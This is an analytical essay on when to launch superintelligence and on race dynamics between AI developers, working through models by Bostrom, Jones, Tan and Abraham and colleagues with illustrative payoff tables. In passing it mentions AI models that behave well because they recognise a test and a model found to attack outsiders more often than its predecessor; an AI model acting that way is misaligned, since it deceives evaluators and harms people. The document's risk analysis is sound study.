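| Yearly risk of another catastrophe | Best delay at λ = 0.5 | Best delay at λ = 0.05 | Failure risk at launch at λ = 0.05 |
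|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 years | 79 years | 2% |
| 1% | 8 years | 36 years | 17% |

Someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive now faces roughly this problem. That weighting makes both D and V enormous, since a successful launch would secure the same future that a failure would destroy. But a delay of a few decades loses almost nothing if humanity could last for millions of years, so the main reason to hurry is that something else might destroy the future first. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best on this view if they lowered the risk of extinction.

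Even so, the risk at launch isn't always tiny. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. Binder concludes that better safety techniques may persuade selfish developers to launch sooner, so spreading the techniques may not always reduce the total risk.

The answer changes even if future generations get less than equal weight. The reader who found the slip in Bostrom's table also considered what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months maximizes people's own life expectancy, at 1,120 years. Accepting 1,008 years instead allows a wait of 11 years, which by Bostrom's formula cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. People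 who still expect to live for a thousand years would hardly notice the loss, so the case for hurrying is quite fragile under these assumptions.

### Growth against survival

The benefit of AI considered so far has mostly been longer life. If the benefit is mainly higher income, people should accept much less risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a society that can use an AI to raise consumption by *g* = 10% a year, but each year of use carries a chance δ (delta) that the AI ends the world. The society chooses how many years to run it.

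One more year of AI gives people extra growth worth 10% of their consumption and a chance δ of losing everything. Jones compares the two using the value of a year of life. American agencies typically value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the society should run the AI. If δ is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, and the society should never turn it on.

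As people get richer, they value another dollar less and staying alive more. They should stop when the value of a year of life reaches *g*/δ times their consumption, or ten times when δ is 1%. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Years of AI use at δ = 1% | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
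| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If γ is 1, enough money can compensate for almost any danger, and people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth is not worth much risk. Jones says the values of δ are made up and uses them to show how much the result depends on δ. Doubling it cuts the time that AI should run from 40 years to zero.

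The delay formula addresses when to launch. Jones's model is closer to the question of how much capability to build at all, because its risk builds up with use and waiting doesn't lower it. If harder alignment means a higher δ, the model supports building less. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding economic growth without AI and the option of pausing to make AI safer. Both additions should make stopping more attractive, because people who stop no longer give up all growth and may get a safer AI later. Houlden's first results on pauses contained a coding error. In the corrected version from August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

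Jones also explains why Bostrom's numbers are so much higher. Growth in consumption has diminishing returns, but if AI extends life, the gain and the danger are both measured in years of life, and large risks become acceptable. Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 4% differ mainly because Bostrom counts years of life and Jones counts income. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but doubts that it will cure ageing should stay close to Jones's cautious figures.

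The same value of life also implies a level of spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considers, at least 1% of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States, is justified without counting future generations. Jones cites the Covid pandemic as a precedent, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

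Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the interests of all future generations, because that argument would also require extreme sacrifices from the present one. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. This directly supports funding safety work, but whether a government should also spend less on capability depends on whether money alone can make AI safe in time.

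### Who gets to take the gamble

Many of Bostrom's critics accept the calculations and object to what they leave out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people want what the model gives them. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, replying under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar objection to the surgery comparison, because a planner would decide for everybody, while a patient decides for himself. People also want things that life-years don't measure, such as for the world not to end.

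Bostrom answers that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. The paper deliberately sets aside future generations, and Bostrom describes concern for existing people as one component of a more plausible view. On this account, governments behave more like guardians of their present citizens than impartial guardians of everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that almost any politician would be horrified if the whole world became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Both seem right about politicians, who discount the future heavily but would still regard the end of humanity as far worse than the deaths of the people it killed.

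Another reader pointed out that, by Bostrom's own definition, the risk can also be the fraction of people a launch would kill. In the simple model, then, a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than killing 97% of humanity for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept the second, and the first is arguably worse, since it may leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model was only meant to show when life expectancy rises, and that it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. Including that decline lowers the figures. But in a version that includes it and assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, people who start at a 50% risk falling by 10% a year should still launch after eight years, with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

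These objections weaken the case for an early launch more than the method itself, because a developer who accepts them can still use the method with a larger D, which gives a longer delay.

### Waiting in order to learn

All the delays so far are for a developer that knows how hard alignment is. In practice the developer doesn't know, which gives it another reason to wait. Economists who study investment have long held that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision is irreversible and the outcome is uncertain. Tan notes that in the standard theory this value rises with the loss a mistake would cause. Launching a superintelligence is about as irreversible as a decision can be, but a developer without rivals can wait a year and still launch the year after.

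Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that λ is 5, a 50% chance that it is 0.5 and a 20% chance that it is 0.05. As before, D is 9V and ρ is 3%.

| Plan | Launch after | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average learning rate, 1.76 | 3.6 years | −1.3V |
| Choose the best fixed date | 33 years | 0.23V |
| Learn the true rate first | 1.5, 10 or 66 years | 0.65V |

A developer that plans for the average case launches far too early. The easy case pulls the average rate up, so the plan treats the middling and hard cases as fairly easy too. Launching at 3.6 years carries a 16% risk of failure if alignment is middling and 83% if it is hard, or 25% overall. A developer that has to commit to a date should wait 33 years, even though it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that alignment is that hard. The long wait makes sense because launching too early can do harm worth nine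 times the benefit, while launching too late loses only some of the benefit.

If the developer can find out which case it is in, the plan becomes almost three times as valuable, because the developer no longer has to wait for decades if alignment is easy. Even if finding out took five years, the plan would still be worth 0.62V. So a developer that is unsure how difficult alignment is should put a lot of money into measuring the difficulty, and a good measurement would shorten the wait more often than lengthen it.

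Now suppose that in the hard case the problem has no solution, so that λ is zero, and that the developer puts the chance of this at 20%. Its failure risk can then never fall below 20%, but with D = 9V it will tolerate only 10%. So even a developer that is 80% sure alignment is solvable should never build the system, unless it can find out whether a solution exists.

Real tests are much worse than the perfect one in this example. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of destroying humanity passes four times out of five. The developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, where safety work goes faster in the later years, testing shortens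 the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. The developer is better off in both, but only by 3% to 4%. The contrast with the near-tripling above suggests that the value of waiting to learn depends mostly on how good the tests are. Models that behave well because they recognise a test would reduce that value further.

Waiting to learn more also helps only if the developer will act on what it learns. Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. On launch day the danger is immediate and the benefits are far away, so the people in charge delay a little longer, and they reason the same way on the next date. Competition would probably prevent this, and Bostrom worries about it mainly where a single actor controls the timing.

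## The argument that leading is best whether alignment is easy or hard

A developer without rivals should usually wait longer if alignment is harder. Once there are rivals, some people argue that the difficulty makes no difference, because a state or company should try to lead in any case. Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever we do.
2. If alignment is easy, whoever builds the system will control it, and we would rather have that control than leave it to a rival.
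3. If alignment is too hard for anyone, the system causes a shared catastrophe, and it makes no difference who built it.
4. So leading is better if alignment is easy and no worse if it is hard, and we should lead.

In this argument, "we" can be a country or a company. If the argument works, leading is a dominant choice, and nobody has to estimate how likely alignment is to be easy or hard. The government that Ana and Ben advise could then make its decision without advice from either of them.

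Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the wider case for racing rests on four assumptions, none of which is about how hard alignment is: AGI is feasible soon, control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who holds that advantage, and some other country is racing or probably will.

### The premise that Jeffrey added

Reasoning of this form can justify absurd choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* values passing at 20 without study and 18 with it, and failing at −3 without study and −5 with it. Not studying is better by 2 whatever the result. But if studying raises the chance of passing from, say, 40% to 80%, studying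 has an expected value of 13.4 and not studying has one of 6.2.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point about nuclear weapons in *The Logic of Decision*. In his example, a country is choosing whether to arm, and its rival will copy whatever it does. The numbers come from Titelbaum.

| | Value if war | Value if peace | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 | 0 | 10% |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 | 80% |

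Disarming is better by 50 in both columns, because war does less damage without nuclear weapons and peace is better without the danger of nuclear accidents. Someone who believes in deterrence will answer that the weapons make war less likely. With the chances of war in the last column, arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. If the chance of war is 10% with arming, disarming is better only if the chance with disarming is below 60%.

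*Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post, quotes Jeffrey's diagnosis that the dominant act is the better one given an extra premise, that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament could try to defend that premise by arguing that the weapons raise the chance of an accidental war by at least as much as they lower the chance of a deliberate attack. That may be true, but she would need evidence about wars and accidents, which the two columns of values don't contain.

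### What leading does to the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a world in which nobody builds advanced AI is worth 0 to us. An aligned system is worth 10 to us if we lead and 4 if a rival leads, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to everyone.

If the failure risk is 10% whoever leads, leading is worth 0 and holding back is worth −5.4, so we should lead. But we may have to cut safety work to get ahead, and the rival may cut its own to keep up. If leading raises the failure risk to 20%, it is worth −10, while holding back is still worth −5.4. The two options are equal when leading raises the risk to 15.4%. Leading is therefore better only if it adds less than 5.4 percentage points of risk, even though it looked at least as good as holding back in every case.

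A defender of the argument could reply that "easy" and "hard" are facts about the technology, which our pace can't change. That is true, but "easy" and "hard" leave out the cases in between, where a patient developer would succeed and a hurried one would fail. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, requires that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. One way to meet this requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Lewis, is to let each state describe how the outcome depends on our acts. For a developer deciding whether to lead, this gives four states.

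| State of the world | Probability | We lead | A rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds whoever leads | 80% | 10 | 4 |
| Alignment fails whoever leads | 10% | −90 | −90 |
| Alignment succeeds only if the rival leads | 10% | −90 | 4 |
| Alignment succeeds only if we lead | 0% | 10 | −90 |

These probabilities give the same failure risks as before, 20% if we lead and 10% if a rival does. Dominance reasoning is now legitimate because our choice can't affect which row is true, but leading isn't dominant. It gains us 6 where anyone would succeed and loses us 94 where only the rival's slower project would. Unless our leading would sometimes prevent a failure, it is the better choice only if the first case is at least about 16 times as likely as the second.

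The table also gives a reason to find out how hard alignment is. If we could learn which row was true before choosing, we would lead in the rows where anyone can succeed and hold back in those where haste is fatal, and the expected value would rise from −5.4 to −0.6. If leading were the best choice in every row, learning the answer could not change this decision. The forum post *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most …* claims more generally that settling the question would affect what humanity should do.

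The safety learning rate determines how much safety we lose by launching early. Suppose we can lead by launching after two years of safety work, and if we hold back, the rival launches after three. On Tan's curve, the two options compare as follows.

| Safety learning rate (λ) | Failure risk if we lead | Failure risk if we hold back | Value of leading | Value of holding back, if a rival's success is worth 4 | Value of holding back, if it is worth −50 |
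|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | almost 0 | 10 | 4 | −50 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 22% | −27 | −17 | −59 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 94% | −86.1 | −84.5 | −87.7 |

If a rival's success is worth 4, we should lead only when λ is above about 1.25, that is, when two years of work give at least a 92% chance of success. In the hardest case, holding back is still slightly better. Leading raises the risk of failure from 94% to 96%, and it has a benefit only if the system works, which is unlikely, so the 2 extra points of risk outweigh the gains from leading. People who think alignment is hopeless tend to treat the two risks as the same and conclude that we may as well lead, but even if failure is certain either way, leading brings it a year sooner.

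The last column reverses the result. Someone who values a rival's success at −50, perhaps because they expect the rival to impose a permanent tyranny, should lead at every learning rate. The slogan is right for them, at least when leading means losing only one year of safety work. The switch comes at about −23, where a rival's success is roughly a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. So two advisers who agree completely about alignment can disagree about whether to lead because one of them fears the rival more.

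How bad a rival's success would be is related to how hard alignment is, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accuses many people of inconsistency because they dismiss worries about alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology, yet insist that we must win the race. If AI develops like electricity, cars or stealth bombers, a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up, so losing is nowhere near as bad as −50. If AI rewrites itself overnight and leaps far ahead, losing could be fatal, but the winner would have no chance to debug one version before facing a vastly stronger one.

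A middle position is that a steady two-year lead might be enough to defeat a rival's military and still leave time for testing. But anyone who claims both that alignment is easy and that defeat would be disastrous needs to explain why both would be true at once.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

Our choice may also affect the probability that anybody builds advanced AI, which the argument assumes is 100% whatever we do. Suppose there were a 40% chance that nobody would build it if we held back. The value of holding back would then rise from −5.4 to −3.2, and the highest failure risk at which we should lead would fall from 15.4% to 13.2%.

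Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. The opponent may decide that racing is the only way to avoid being dominated, or wrongly come to believe that mutual restraint is impossible. They also represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

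That is true only in the strict sense of dominance. If the opponent holds back, racing and holding back now both get 3, but if the opponent races, racing still gets 1 and holding back gets 0. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better. The stronger objection is that our racing affects the opponent's choice. If we treat their payoffs as real quantities and suppose that our racing makes the opponent race with 90% probability, racing is worth 1.2. Holding back is better if it brings that probability below 60%.

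People who develop a dangerous technology because they expect a rival to build it anyway may overestimate the rival, as the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to think he had. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

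Rivals' choices can also be correlated without either causing the other. Two labs with similar staff and incentives may reason alike, so one lab's decision to hold back is evidence that the other will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether a lab should weigh this evidence when deciding what to do. Under evidential decision theory it should, but under causal decision theory only the effects of its decision matter, and these don't include the rival's choice. In the standard example, two psychological twins play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, and under causal decision theory each should defect.

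The objection to the dominance argument doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because it relies on ordinary causal effects. A lab that cuts testing to launch sooner makes its own system more dangerous, and governments that watch each other's programmes react to what they see.

The argument that somebody will build frontier AI anyway is more convincing for a developer whose withdrawal would not affect its rivals. If one of several labs withdraws and the rest continue at the same pace, the risk of failure hardly changes, and the lab may have given up its influence for nothing. A developer capable of leading is less likely to be in that position, because its rivals are trying to catch it.

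### Tan's race to launch

Tan turns the argument into a model in which even a very costly catastrophe doesn't stop a race. Two players are ready to deploy AGI. The one who goes first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of an aligned system, S is the follower's share of it, π is the chance that the system is aligned, D is the harm a catastrophe does to each player, and I is the leader's investment. The leader gets its share of V if alignment succeeds, suffers D if it fails, and pays I either way. The follower doesn't pay I but still suffers D if alignment fails.

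Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −400, the chance of success is 0.7, the investment is 10 and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader expects 70 from the prize, minus 120 for the catastrophe and 10 for the investment, for a total of −60. The follower expects −120. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would be worth zero, but each would rather lead than follow.

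Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes the catastrophe term, because it is the same in both. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV − I. A player wants to go first whenever this is positive, which means whenever the prize is above the preemption threshold:

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

The survival threshold is the prize at which the leader expects to gain anything at all from deploying:

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

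Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this range, a player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −60 | −120 | 14 | 186 |
| 800 | −180 | −240 | 14 | 357 |
| 4,000 | −1,140 | −1,200 | 14 | 1,729 |

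However bad the catastrophe, the leader does better than the follower by 60, and a prize of 100 is enough to make both players want to go first. A larger D raises only the survival threshold, so the suicide region grows. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. The gap that grows is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold.)

The leader in Tan's model bears its full share of the catastrophe and deploys anyway, because it would bear the same share as a follower. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a more familiar problem, in which firms that deploy unverified AI agents keep the gains and leave society with the risk. An impartial planner in Tan's model would also count the follower's loss. With D at 400, the two players' combined expected payoff is −180, and the planner would want deployment only if the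 prize were at least 357.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so waiting is worth about zero instead of −120. The catastrophe term then stays in the comparison, and with the same numbers a first strike would need a prize of 186 to be worthwhile. As nuclear war becomes more destructive, the required prize rises and a first strike becomes less attractive.

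### What does not cancel

Tan's comparison depends on the chance of success but not on how bad the catastrophe would be. With a prize of 100 and an investment of 10, going first is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. Players who think alignment is nearly impossible will stay out of the race even if they ignore the catastrophe, because they don't expect to win anything.

If both players can launch at any time and the prize stays at 100, each wants to launch just before the other. If A plans to launch when the chance of success reaches 70%, B would rather launch at 69%, A would then prefer 68%, and so on down to 10%, where launching first no longer has any advantage. At that point, each player's expected payoff is −360.

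On Tan's curve, where a lower λ means harder alignment, the chance of success reaches 10% after about a week of safety work if λ is 5, 11 weeks if it is 0.5 and five years if it is 0.02. Harder alignment delays the launch, but the risk of failure at launch is 90% in all three cases, because competition sets it at the level where the expected prize just covers the investment. A smaller required investment or a bigger prize would raise the risk further.

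Tan's result depends on the premise Jeffrey identified. The follower's payoff contains the same chance of success as the leader's, so if we wait, the rival deploys at the same moment and with the same risk we would have taken. Tan defends this assumption by modelling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Abraham and colleagues model the earlier choice of whether to accelerate at all, and in their model restraint can be stable if the shared loss is large enough.

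Even when a race is under way, the rival may slow down once nobody is chasing it. If our waiting lets the rival raise its chance of success from 70% to 85%, the payoff from following becomes −60, the same as from leading, and any further improvement makes waiting better. Reaching 85% means halving the rival's failure risk, which takes another seven weeks if λ is 5, 17 months if it is 0.5 and 35 years if it is 0.02. So a rival that slows down slightly is enough to justify holding back if alignment is easy, but hardly any rival would take long enough if alignment is very hard.

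A worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive if waiting lowers its probability at all. With D at 800, the rival's chance of success has to rise only to 77.5% for waiting to be better. The rival might also not deploy at all, and waiting is better if the chance of that is above 50% when D is 400, or above 25% when D is 800. Tan accepts part of this, granting that a leader who can verify that its rival is years from deploying can ignore the race for a while.

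Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the follower kept 45% of the prize, following would be worth −88.5 and leading −91.5, so neither player would want to lead. One of Tan's proposed remedies, an agreement to share the prize, relies on this effect.

### Believing that one is the safer developer

Many developers would object that they and their rivals aren't equally careful. If a developer believes that its own chance of success is higher than its rival's, it has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

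D × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success)

Suppose a developer gives itself a 70% chance and its rival 50%. With D at 400, the premium is 80, and the advantage of leading rises from 60 to 140. The developer would now deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Even a difference of 2.5 percentage points would cover the investment of 10 without a prize. The premium also grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race.

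Tan finds this belief in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei and Musk are good examples. According to Tan, Amodei wants to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards, and Musk founded xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Tan attributes to Altman the remark that democratic AGI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. That remark is mostly about who would control an aligned system, and someone could agree with it without thinking that American labs are better at alignment.

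A developer that really is more careful has a good argument for leading. In the earlier example, if our leading lowered the failure risk from 10% to 5%, leading would be worth 5 and holding back −5.4. But the developer has to compare its own system, built at the speed needed to lead, with the system its rival would build if nobody were rushing it. Suppose the careful developer's learning rate is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.5. If the careful developer launches after two years and the rival would have taken three, the careful developer's failure risk is 30% and the rival's would have been 22%. To make up for the lost year, the careful developer would have to learn 50% faster than the rival.

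The company also has to judge its own safety accurately. In its launch assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic missed how much more often the model attacked outsiders than an earlier model did. A company that can misjudge its own model by that much probably can't tell whether it is 2.5 points safer than a competitor whose unreleased systems it has never seen.

If every developer believes it is the safest, at most one can be right. Imagine two developers who care only about preventing a catastrophe, not about winning the prize. Each puts its own chance of success at 70% and the other's at 50%, but the true chance is 60% for both. Each expects to be 70 better off going first than letting the other do so, even after paying for the investment. So they race, and the true expected payoff is −170 for the winner and −160 for the loser. If neither had deployed, both would have got zero. They want the same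 thing, and they could avoid the race if each trusted the other's assessment of itself as much as its own.

### The unilateralist's curse

The saviour premium is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan presents it as a version of the curse. In the curse, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, several people who care only about the common good could each take some action that affects everyone. They make independent errors in judging whether the action would be good, and its value doesn't depend on who takes it. The group goes wrong even though nobody thinks they are better than anyone else. The saviour premium, by contrast, consists entirely of beliefs about who should act.

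Suppose the true value of an action is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is worthwhile. With *n* people, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 82% for ten. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and in a larger group that member's estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

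Launching a dangerous AI system fits this description when several labs could each do it alone. If five labs could launch and four think it would be a disaster, the fifth can still go ahead in good faith. The saviour premium makes this worse, because a lab that doubts whether anybody should launch may launch anyway to stop a rival it trusts less from doing it first.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Sensible bidders at an auction bid cautiously because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the object most. A lab should likewise ask how good a launch is likely to be, given that it is the only lab in favour. In one version of their model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, someone who is the only person able to act should do so on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate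 above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for one above 1.

Real labs' errors are correlated because the labs hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same tests. This reduces the danger from a single overly optimistic lab, but it also makes agreement among the labs weaker evidence that a launch is safe.

The curse can also work against caution. When an action needs everyone's consent, the most sceptical party decides whether it happens. If five governments all have to ratify a treaty limiting AI, and its true value is 1, the same calculation gives a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

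## When the risk of failure makes mutual restraint stable

Governments may be tempted to break a treaty even after they have all ratified it. The treaty would fail in a prisoner's dilemma but could hold in a stag hunt, where neither side gains by racing while the other holds back. In several models, a high enough risk of failure turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If these models are right, governments that think alignment is hard should be more hopeful about agreements, which is nearly the opposite of what Tan's model suggests.

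A purely selfish actor may have no reason to hurry, as Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest over superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The models add an estimate of how high the risk has to be for mutual restraint to be stable.

### The threshold in the RAND model

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that builds AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, the expected harm from building AGI in a hurry.

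A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the value of this head start exceeds the shared cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the head start is worth 20. The table shows one country's payoffs on either side of that threshold.

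| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline, *c* = 10** | 60 | 30 |
| **Accelerate, *c* = 10** | 70 | 50 |
| **Baseline, *c* = 30** | 60 | 10 |
| **Accelerate, *c* = 30** | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other country does, but when *c* is 30, a country that breaks mutual restraint loses 10. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 400 for each country, mutual restraint becomes stable when accelerating adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

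Abraham and colleagues include misuse and instability between great powers in the cost *c*, along with misalignment. A government that thinks alignment is easy could therefore still be in a stag hunt because it expects a race to end in war.

But a country that loses control of its AGI doesn't collect the prize, and the model treats the prize and the cost as independent, which its authors list as a limitation. This matters if alignment is so hard that even a careful project would almost certainly fail. Haste then adds very little harm, and *c* counts only that added harm, so the formula misleadingly seems to bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the countries receive A and B only if alignment succeeds, and each loses 400 if it fails. The baseline pace allows three years of safety work and the accelerated pace two, and the probability of success follows Tan's curve.

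| Safety learning rate (λ) | Failure risk at baseline | Failure risk if anyone accelerates | Gain from accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 37% | −54 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 96% | −8 |

With these numbers, mutual restraint is stable whenever λ is below about 1.5, meaning that two years of safety work would leave a failure risk of at least 5%. A side that cheats loses most when alignment is moderately hard. It loses only a little in the hardest case, because careful development would probably have failed as well.

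### Choosing again every year

Countries can also change their pace as they go. In the repeated version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *q*, and the countries then collect interim returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. When each country fixes its pace for good, mutual restraint is stable if

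[(1 − *q*)/*q*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < C − F

Abraham and colleagues say that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the returns earned in the meantime then matter more. This helps only if countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together (C) than by going fast alone (F). F is probably larger, since a company with better models can usually sell more. If *q* is 0.9 and a country earns 7 a round by accelerating alone, against 5 when both stay at baseline, restraint is stable only if *c* is above 38, nearly twice the threshold in the single-round game.

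Restraint becomes much easier if each country can respond to the other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay at baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for ever. This sustains restraint if

*c* + [*q*/(1 − *q*)](C − D) > (1 − *q*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *q*(F − D)

When D is also 5, *c* has to exceed only 3.8, a tenth of the previous figure, because a side that cheats keeps its head start for one round, and there is only a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that round. But this assumes that the rival notices immediately. If the rival took five rounds to notice, *c* would have to be above 16, and if it took ten, above 25.

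Repeated play doesn't encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do the prospects of new "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes existential risk that accumulates over time.

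### How bad failure is compared with victory

Many people who think restraint is impossible accept that AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be so easy and tempting. The writer Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas on the view that worries safety advocates, building AGI is the same act as using it, so the loser never gets to retaliate. Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50%.

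Papenhausen (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, answers Ash with a simple model. Winning with an aligned system is worth W, and losing to a rival's aligned system is worth −W. D, a negative number, is the value of doom, and if nobody builds the system both sides get zero. Let *f* be the failure risk. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *f*)W + *f*D, which is better than zero only if *f* is below

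W/(W − D)

Above that level the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure, if doom is only as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Restraint in this model doesn't depend on retaliation, because a country that breaks the agreement should expect to harm itself even if nobody responds.

The threshold is also the highest risk that a developer without rivals would accept if it had to either launch now or never launch, so it varies as much as people's views on that choice. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, which count only years of life, the threshold is 97%, and anyone who values AI in that way is in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk. A commenter under the post raised a similar worry about leaders who hope that superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. Papenhausen doubts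 that governments consider life extension in these decisions, but says that the heads of AI companies very well might.

How much a side has to trust its rival depends on how far the risk exceeds the threshold. These figures follow from the same payoffs.

| Failure risk | Trust needed if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if doom is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | no amount is enough | 100% |
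| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

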